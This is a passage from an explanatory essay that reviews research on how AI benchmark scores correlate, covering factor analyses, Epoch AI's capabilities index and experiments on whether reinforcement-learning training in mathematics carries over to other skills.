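They also predicted how well models would act as *agents*, carrying out tasks over many steps, such as using a computer or playing a game. This is closer to the programmer's situation, because acting as an agent is quite different from answering test questions. They used 27 chat models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They set aside the best tenth of the models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and fitted the formula to the rest. Those remaining models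 all scored more than 10% below the ones set aside, but the formula still predicted the missing scores accurately. HumanEval, the programming benchmark, had a large weight in both predictions, so coding skill helped predict skill as an agent.

The formula took GPT-4's results on the standard tests as input, including 86% on MMLU and 87% on HumanEval. The curve that converts such results into an agent score came from the weaker models. Making the same prediction about medical advice would require first testing a range of weaker models on giving it, though not necessarily many. In a separate analysis of school mathematics, twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, although twelve chosen at random did much worse. The agent result also rests on one model in one collection and two in the other, which is a small sample for a claim about prediction.

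In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on models released later. By 1 September they had 20 new models to test from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model at the time. The predictions held up on the emergent tasks. On school mathematics they were somewhat off when the models answered without working through the steps, but they followed the general trend and were better than predictions based on compute. Ruan and colleagues also fitted the formula to harder benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, and considered the forecasts reasonable.

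The method did worst on a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet. The predicted curve rose with the real one but didn't match it. Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of their eight benchmarks covers the ability the task needs. If so, the method is least reliable where the programmer would most like to use it, on questions unlike any that researchers have already tested.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Their developers had mostly improved them by adding data and compute, and verifiable-reward training, which can improve a single skill, was not yet common. Ruan and colleagues assume that no model saw the benchmark questions during training, and they studied models with simple prompts rather than ones that reason at length before answering. Their formula is good evidence that abilities rose together under those conditions, but data from newer models is needed to show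 whether they still do.

### A general factor, as in human intelligence tests

Psychologists have studied people's scores across mental tests for a century. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, a pattern known as the *positive manifold*. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) looked for the same pattern among AI models.

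They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and publish test results. Most were adaptations of a few originals, so counting each one separately would exaggerate the amount of independent evidence. They removed near-duplicates by comparing the models' data and then their names and sizes, which left 591 models. Two looser filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

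Each model had scores on 12 tests, which Ilić and Gignac chose to represent reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They found strong evidence of a positive manifold and a general factor across the 12 tests. They also found a smaller factor that covered only knowledge and reading. Some models were therefore better or worse at those subjects than their general ability would predict. Models with more parameters scored higher on both factors, with diminishing returns. (Size may be more than one influence among several: Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors, and Ruan and colleagues' first component, are largely stand-ins for it.)

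Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", deliberately avoiding the word intelligence. They leave open whether it reflects an ability to solve new problems or only a large store of learnt material. A user can rank models by the factor in either case, but the distinction matters when her question is new, because a model that relies on learnt material may do worse than its general score suggests.

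*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variation, described the scores better than one. Ilić (2023) found that one factor explained 85% of the variation on two other sets of benchmarks. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the number of factors that researchers report depends on which models and tests they include and how much detail they want to keep. Ruan and colleagues' table, for example, has a large first component and two smaller ones that still improve predictions.

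### Correlations between current benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated how closely the benchmarks in its database agree. The database covers models from GPT-2 (2019) to 2025. Epoch used rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the models and ignore the gaps between scores, because scores level off as models approach 100%, so the relation between an easy benchmark and a hard one is rarely linear.

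Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or "other") and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its description of the analysis, and the description also swaps the 0.79 and 0.68 figures. The summary's order is almost certainly right, because Epoch also writes that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them.

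The individual correlations are noisy because Epoch included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median across many pairs is less noisy than any one of them, but Epoch notes that selection affects it too, and that some of the agreement comes from comparing models released years apart.

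The high correlations led Epoch to build a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(c-d)}},$$

where $c$ is the model's general capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch estimates all of these at once from the scores of many models. Suppose that a benchmark had a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 would then be expected to score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index value, and a good result on a hard benchmark tells Epoch more about it than a good result on an easy one.

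Epoch's index has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 150. When the index was launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the length of software tasks that a model could complete half the time, as measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The index alone can be used to rank models, but estimating how well a model will do on a particular benchmark also requires that benchmark's curve, which Epoch can draw only if enough models have taken the test.

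Epoch also calculates separate indices for some fields. In its example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but worse elsewhere. Someone who knew only its mathematics index would slightly overestimate its ability in other subjects. A highly specialised model can have a low general index even if it excels in its own field. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which inflates their models' indices.

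The rank correlations between single benchmarks and the index had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. Some correlation is automatic because each benchmark is an input to the index. Even with this overlap, at least one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.46, which means it ranked the models quite differently from the rest.

### One factor across 156 models

The largest recent analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), uses scores that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

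The method was factor analysis, which differs slightly from PCA. It assumes that each standardised score is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the benchmark:

$$x_i=\lambda_i\,g+e_i.$$

Here $g$ is the model's *general capability factor*, a single dimension that all the benchmarks share. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between benchmark $i$ and that factor, and $e_i$ is everything else, including chance. To decide how many factors to keep, Haznitrama and colleagues compared their data with random numbers. Only one factor was larger than random numbers would produce, and it accounted for 75% of the variation. These were the loadings:

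| Benchmark | Main content | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 0.834 |
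| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions on many subjects | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Serving simulated customers | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 0.768 |

If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. That product is $0.870\times0.943=0.82$ for competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.67 for competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. Across all the pairs, it ranges from 0.63 to 0.87. The programmer's transfer coefficient of 0.7 is therefore realistic for newer models too, as long as she is comparing models from a wide range of ability and both fields have tests like these.

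Haznitrama and colleagues draw a less reassuring conclusion from the same result, that if ten benchmarks give almost identical information, they may all be measuring one thing. Most of these benchmarks are written tests with definite answers, and none is devoted to medicine, forecasting or personal advice. Finding a general factor across similar tests can't show that it extends to very different ones.

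### Tests that were meant to be different

Researchers adapted three tests that psychologists use to measure people's basic mental abilities. In one, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing and has to work out what belongs there. In another, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any that can't contain one. In the third, the test-taker matches cards according to an unstated rule that changes without warning. Each test had text and image versions, and ten models took them, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

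The combined score on the new tests followed the general factor closely. It correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks (the ten above and one that includes images). But the image version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09.

The reversals between individual models could be large. On the harder text version of the box test, GPT-5 scored a perfect 1 and Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.76. On the pattern test with images, GPT-5 got about 28% of the answers right and Qwen3-VL got 49%. Guessing among the eight options would have given 12.5%, and people average 81%.

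Ten models are too few to settle whether this test is an exception. The approximate 95% interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from −0.57 to 0.68, so the true relation could be as strong as the typical one between benchmarks of different kinds. The interval around 0.86 runs from 0.50 to 0.97. However, results on the pattern test had a correlation of 0.87 with results on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, across the six models that had taken both, which makes it less likely that the pattern test measured only noise. It plausibly measures a real ability that the standard benchmarks miss. The weakness seems to lie in handling images, since the same models did much better on the text versions of these tasks.

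Scores on tests that share a label can also be weakly correlated. Haznitrama and colleagues paired the text version of the box test with a benchmark that makes similar demands on long text, and the card test with a benchmark of switching between tasks. The correlations were 0.43 and 0.24, and with ten models neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. They think the new tests were more demanding because a model had to keep updating its view at every step. An evaluator who chose a model by its score on one test of "flexible thinking" could still have picked one that did poorly on another.

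### The odds for a pair of models

If abilities are jointly normal and scores on two benchmarks have correlation $r$, the better of two randomly chosen models on one benchmark is also better on the other with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin r$. This probability is 75% at Epoch's median correlation for benchmarks of different kinds and 80% at its median for benchmarks of the same kind, compared with 50% for picking at random. A model that is better in one measured field is therefore probably better in another measured field.

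## Why benchmark scores move together, and whether they still do among current models

To judge whether a model's lead in mathematics is also a reason to trust it on questions that no benchmark covers, such as whether the programmer should leave her job, we need to know why the scores rise together.

### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why benchmark scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability.

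Past AI systems include both narrow and general ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook programs built for particular language tasks.

Suppose three developers release one model each, and the models score 40%, 60% and 80% on mathematics, and the same on code and on medicine. Every correlation is 1, and a single principal component captures all the variation. This could happen because the models differ in one general ability (the deep world), or because the developers had different amounts of money and each spent it evenly on the three subjects (the contingent world). The two explanations predict different scores only on a subject that none of the developers worked on, such as the rules for renting out a flat in Lisbon. In the deep world, the models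 would score 40%, 60% and 80% on that as well. In the contingent world, they might all score 30%, whatever their mathematics scores.

Even in the contingent world, the programmer could infer something about a model's ability in medicine from its ability in mathematics, because a developer that could afford to train a model well on mathematics could probably afford to do the same for medicine. But she would be judging the developer's budget and priorities, and her conclusion would hold only for subjects the developer chose to work on. Good mathematics justifies much trust in a subject that nobody has trained for or tested only in the deep world.

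To tell the worlds apart, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that no model was trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general component. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Unusual benchmarks also tend to get attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make skills look more separate than they are. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent world than anything in the scores, though training on such data could still improve other skills.

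### Claudiness

Epoch also ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation, and the weights Epoch lists for it are all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 to 0.30. With twenty or more equally correlated benchmarks, a first component that captured half the variation would imply a correlation of a little under 0.5 between any two of them.

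These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
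| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Models score high on this component if they are better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from their general level. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models from Anthropic. The five lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

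The Claude models could be good at advanced mathematics in absolute terms even though it has a negative weight on the second component. Principal component analysis makes each component uncorrelated with the earlier ones and sets its weights at right angles to theirs. Since the first component's weights are positive, the second must have both positive and negative weights, whatever the data look like.

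The evidence for Claudiness is weak by itself. Epoch compared its components with those from random data of the same shape and found the second one only borderline significant. It also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which for a Claude model are often other Claude models, so this step may have exaggerated how alike they are. But pure noise would be unlikely to put one developer's models at the top and another's at the bottom, and the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. Epoch treats it as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. Someone impressed by a model's work as a coding agent therefore has reason to expect slightly less of it in other fields, but this component is much smaller than the general one. The ten models at the two ends date from 2024 and 2025, and a developer can change its priorities with the next release.

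### Release date, size and shared data

Two unrelated skills will correlate across models if both improve every year, because newer models are better at both. Epoch gives this as part of the reason METR's measure of task length correlates so closely with scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from release dates. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date explained between 47%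 and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component captured 77% of the remaining variation.

Dates therefore account for part of the agreement but not most of it. A straight line fits an S-shaped rise imperfectly, so the 77% may still include some of the effect of time. Competition mathematics still had a correlation of 0.86 with graduate-level science, while school mathematics had one of 0.47. Hard mathematics is therefore a better guide to a model's grasp of science than easy mathematics.

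Newer models also tend to be larger, and size could raise all the scores at once. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks, which ranged from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters.

He argued that factor analysis ignores an AI model's size, and that observational scaling laws include size but don't allow for errors specific to each test. He combined them in a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and those abilities, plus error, produce the scores.

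Ordinary factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis and converted the scores to a log-odds scale, the variation was spread over three main factors (41%, 36% and 14%). He concludes that the general factor is an illusion created by size. But converting the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale is enough to explain why the single factor broke up.

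The prediction test was also inconclusive. Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of scores on it and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for the scaling-law method and 3.56 for size alone. His model did better than the scaling-law method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.64$). Size alone did much worse than both, so scores on other tasks contain a good deal of information about an AI model that its size does not.

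Even if size fully explained why benchmark scores move together, it would not be a mistake to trust a model in one domain because it does well in another. If large models are better at both mathematics and medicine because they are large, a model's mathematics score still predicts its medicine score. The prediction fails only among models of the same size, because size no longer distinguishes them.

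Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer points out that this could make scores correlate even if models had no general mechanism for solving problems, because a model that absorbed more of the text would do better on everything the text covers. Such a model would do better on medical questions, since textbooks and trial reports are online, but not on questions about the finances of the start-up that wants to hire the programmer.

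### Which tests, and how hard

Developers train for the benchmarks by which the public judges them. Compared with the things people ask models to do, the benchmarks in a database therefore come disproportionately from subjects that several developers decided to improve at the same time. Scores in those subjects would rise together in the contingent world too.

Benchmarks also stop being useful when the best models approach full marks, because the remaining differences are mostly chance. Krakauer's fitted curves level off at about 94% for MMLU and 92% for graduate-level science. This *saturation* can raise correlations in a sample spanning many years, because a saturated test still separates old models from new ones, which adds to the general component. It can lower correlations among recent models, because the test barely separates them.

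Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval (the programming test) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and took this as a sign that coding and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. Saturation is a more likely cause, because MMLU-Pro dates from 2024 and most of the models with scores on both tests are therefore recent ones that do very well on HumanEval. The loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found across 156 models imply a correlation of $0.926\times0.825=0.76$ between MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, a newer programming benchmark.

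### Comparing models of similar strength

The programmer is probably choosing between current models, which are much closer to each other in ability than a 2022 chatbot is to a current one. This narrower range weakens the correlation between their scores, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose that standing in medicine is $y=rx+e$, where $x$ is standing in mathematics and $e$ is everything else, with variance $1-r^2$. Across all models, $x$ has a standard deviation of 1. In a narrower group it has a standard deviation of $u$, while $e$ varies as much as before. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ is then $ru^2$ and the variance of $y$ is $r^2u^2+1-r^2$, so the correlation within the group is

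$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

If $r=0.7$ and the spread halves, the correlation falls to $r'=0.35/\sqrt{0.51+0.1225}=0.44$. The last column below gives the chance that, of two models, the one better at mathematics is also better at medicine.

| Spread in mathematics | Correlation | Chance that the better model is better at both |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.70 | 75% |
| Half | 0.44 | 65% |
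| A quarter | 0.24 | 58% |

In every row, a model that is one standard deviation better at mathematics, on the original scale, is predicted to be 0.7 standard deviations better at medicine. But few pairs of leading models differ that much in mathematics, so other influences account for more of the difference in their medical ability.

This formula assumes that the group has a narrow range of scores only in mathematics. People usually call a model "leading" because it is strong overall, which narrows the range in medicine too and lowers the correlation much further. Among models with about the same total, one that is ahead in mathematics has to be behind in medicine. If two standardised scores have a correlation of 0.7, their sum has a variance of 3.4 and their difference has a variance of 0.6. The correlation is $(3.4-0.6)/(3.4+0.6)=0.7$. If the standard deviation of the sum halves, its variance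 falls to 0.85 and the correlation becomes $(0.85-0.6)/(0.85+0.6)=0.17$.

A weak correlation among leading models is therefore compatible with a strong common ability that they all have in nearly equal amounts.

### The general component by period

Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks (MMLU, school mathematics, competition mathematics and HumanEval). Release dates should matter much less within a period.

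| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to a time when every developer followed the same recipe of larger models and more data. The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through long chains of steps before answering. In that period, a second component grew to explain about a third of the variation and appeared to separate models that search deeply from models that recall widely.

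Four models on four benchmarks are too few to support that reading, and Krakauer calls the result descriptive. He tested the earlier periods by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real relation between benchmarks. In 5% of shuffles with seven models, the first component still captured at least 64% of the variation. Chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models. The last row is therefore compatible with either no general factor or one about as strong as before.

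The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, and the first component was well above chance in both periods. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers tuned models for code and others adopted new designs. Range restriction could also explain it. By the formula above, halving the spread of models would lower a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72, and the average correlation he observed fell from 0.90 to 0.73. On his five-benchmark set, the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models closer to full marks have less room to differ.

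Krakauer also infers that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. When he removed the general component from the scores of all 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. But the general component is close to a plain average of the five benchmarks. Subtracting an average leaves remainders that add up to zero, so if one is high, the others must on the whole be low. If the five remainders have equal spread, this alone forces their average correlation to −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53).

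### A Chinese benchmark with weak correlations

The strongest evidence for separate skills comes from *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 304 models on about 208,000 questions in Chinese. The questions were sorted into 22 dimensions across areas such as healthcare, finance, law, reasoning and the use of software tools. The average correlation between pairs of dimensions was 0.26, which the paper reports as an *anisotropy index* of 0.74 (one minus the average correlation).

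Scores in professional fields had correlations of 0.54 to 0.61 with one another, but only 0.26 with scores in general abilities such as reasoning and language. Inferring a model's ability in medicine from its ability in mathematics relies on the weaker correlation. At 0.26, the better of two models at reasoning would also be better in a professional field about 58% of the time, and a model two standard deviations above average at reasoning would be expected to be only about 0.5 standard deviations above average in that field.

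Nearly half the questions were new, and a fifth were private cases from companies in finance and medicine, so the models were less likely to have seen them. Fang and colleagues say that 41% of the models showed signs of overfitting to popular benchmarks. These models averaged 73 on C-Eval, an established Chinese test, and 48.5 on the new specialised professional tasks. A good score on a familiar test is evidently a poor guide to performance on an unfamiliar one.

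However, skills may be less separate than the index suggests. If professional fields correlate at above 0.5 with one another and at 0.26 with general abilities, the overall average can be 0.26 only if the remaining pairs correlate at less than 0.26. Some of the models were also specialists. Agent systems scored 74.8 on tool use, against 62.4 for commercial models, and Fang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to developers training the agent systems on the exact format the benchmark expects for tool requests. Format errors lower a correlation even if the underlying abilities are similar.

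Their second measure is hard to reconcile with the index. They ranked the models three times, with most weight on general, professional or reasoning skills each time, and found that models moved 11.4 places on average, compared with about 5 on two older Chinese benchmarks. From this they conclude that modern models are highly specialised. But 11.4 places is less than 4% of a ranking of 304 models. If overall scores are roughly normal, shifts that small imply a correlation of about 0.99 between the rankings. If the skills correlated at only 0.26, models should have moved several times as far.

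### Replies in defence of a general factor

The general component also appears among models released within short periods, which is the best reply to the objection about release dates. On Krakauer's five-benchmark set, it accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Shuffled scores almost never produced shares that large. Krakauer considers this the strongest evidence against a purely statistical explanation, although each result depends on only seven models. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a single factor, using newer and harder tests than Krakauer's, including a 2025 mathematics competition.

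None of this shows that the factor is a single ability. Psychologists have argued about the same point since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that people's test scores correlate because of general intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of them, even without a general ability. Krakauer accordingly distinguishes the correlation, which everyone accepts, from the claim that one capacity causes it.

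Thomson's account falls between the deep and contingent worlds. A competition problem and a question about two heart drugs might both require a model to track several conditions and notice when a step doesn't follow, while only the second requires knowledge of drug interactions. Improving these shared processes would then help in fields nobody had trained for, in proportion to how much each field depends on those processes.

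Scores from finished models can't show which account is right, because developers improve many things at once between releases. The direct test is to train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change.

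## Whether training on checkable problems improves other abilities

Suppose a developer copies a language model, trains the copy further on mathematics problems alone, and gives both models the same medical exam. Both have the same size and first learnt from the same text, so any difference in their scores must come from the mathematics training or chance.

The experiment measures how much a model's medical ability improves when training targets only its mathematics, which is a narrower quantity than the transfer coefficient. Even if that improvement were zero, mathematics scores would still help the programmer choose a chatbot for medical questions, as they would in the contingent world.

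The results are harder to interpret than the design suggests. Practice on mathematics problems may teach a model to reason more carefully, but it also teaches the model to stop once it has an answer and to put that answer where a scoring program checks for it. Any of these can raise a medical exam score, but only careful reasoning is the kind of ability the programmer hopes will carry over.

### Eighteen released models

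Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, first studied models that other groups had already trained. From 466 models on Hugging Face, they selected 18 whose developers had improved them by reinforcement learning and made the training data public. They compared each model with its starting model on 16 benchmarks. Four tested mathematics, seven programming, and five depended on knowledge: two medical, one legal, one financial, and one on whether statements agree with a table.

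Scores rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 in the others. Training on either mathematics or code seemed to improve scores in both. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, while those trained only on code gained 9.5 in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. On the knowledge tests, scores fell by 0.3 points for models trained on mathematics, code or both.

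The models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse in their own training field. Changes ranged from −26 to +30 points in that field and from −28 to +24 outside it. The out-of-field changes have a standard deviation of 13 points, so their average, a fall of 3.19, has a standard error of about 3 and is compatible with no effect. The evidence is somewhat better for the weaker claim that gains are usually smaller outside the training field, which was true of 13 of the 18 models.

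### Three controlled runs

The released models also differed in their training recipes, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learnt to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from a different area (mathematics, programming or knowledge subjects) under the same settings, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

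| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
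| Law (LegalBench) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Finance (FinBench) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Mathematics training helped with programming, but the reverse is doubtful, because the copy trained on code lost nearly five points on school mathematics. When Hu and colleagues pooled the tests, no copy improved by a statistically significant amount outside its own field, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse there.

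In this experiment, mathematics training had almost no effect on knowledge tasks. The copy trained on mathematics scored higher than before on eight of the 12 tests outside mathematics, and its pooled loss of 1.8 points comes mostly from one finance benchmark, the only test with a large fall. Finance scores fell for all three copies, including the one trained on knowledge subjects, so the cause is probably not specific to mathematics. Law scores barely changed, and one medical test rose by two points while the other fell by three.

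Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the steps that different problems require. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of fields using the Jeffreys divergence,

$$J(p,q)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of steps of type $i$ in the two fields. It is zero when the mixes are identical. If one field were 40% planning and 60% execution and another were 20% planning and 80% execution, it would be about 0.20. The measured values were 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks.

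The order fits their explanation, but three numbers are too few to establish it, and the steps came from a much stronger model than the ones they trained. A simpler explanation fits equally well. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, while a question about two heart drugs depends on facts that a model can't learn from mathematics problems.

### Answers the scorer could not read

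Some of the scores can't be measuring ability. One of the 18 models, trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on the test about statements and tables. Each statement is either true or false, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score of 7% means that the scoring program usually failed to find an answer it recognised. Another model, trained on finance, fell from 32.6% to 12.8% on PubMedQA, where the possible answers are yes, no and maybe and guessing would give about a third. (The main text gives these two scores as 3.26% and 1.28%, but the detailed results show that the decimal point has slipped.)

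The same problem can inflate gains. The model with the largest gain in its own field, 30 points, started from a base model that solved 50% of competition problems but only 11% of school problems, which are easier. The base model also passed only 0.5% of one set of basic programming tasks, while the trained model passed 77%. Training evidently taught the model to present its answers properly, though it may also have taught it other things. This one model accounts for a good part of the average gain in mathematics from code training.

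Hu and colleagues also repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It improved by 6.5 points in mathematics and by 1.4 points elsewhere, a small but statistically significant gain. They treat the result as a replication because the gap between the two figures was about five points in both runs. But the effect on other skills was negative in the first run and positive in this one, so whether mathematics training helped or harmed those skills depended on the starting model. The Llama model's MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems could not have taught it that much medicine, so format is again the likely reason.

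### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Training on mathematics with an automatic check differs from training on conversation with a reward model in both the questions and the scoring. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Each run used 5,000 prompts and took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

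The prompts came from three pools: competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. For the first two pools, either a checker compared the model's final answer with the known one or a reward model scored the whole response without access to the known answer. Chat requests have no known answer, so only the reward model could score the responses to them.

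Two of the tests used open-ended requests. On Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each reply with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is a weighted share of wins. AlpacaEval works similarly, but it compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length. The other columns show the share of correct answers.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA (graduate science) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
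|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics problems with a checker raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. The score on graduate-level science did not change. However, the science test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and two runs of the same recipe differed by 4 points. A modest gain or loss could therefore have gone unnoticed.

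On open-ended requests, mathematics training delivered part of what chat training did. The share is

$$\frac{\text{score after mathematics}-\text{score of raw model}}{\text{score after chat}-\text{score of raw model}},$$

which is $37.7/52.9=71\%$ on Arena-Hard and $25.6/56.9=45\%$ on AlpacaEval. This seems like a lot of transfer from problems that have nothing to do with conversation.

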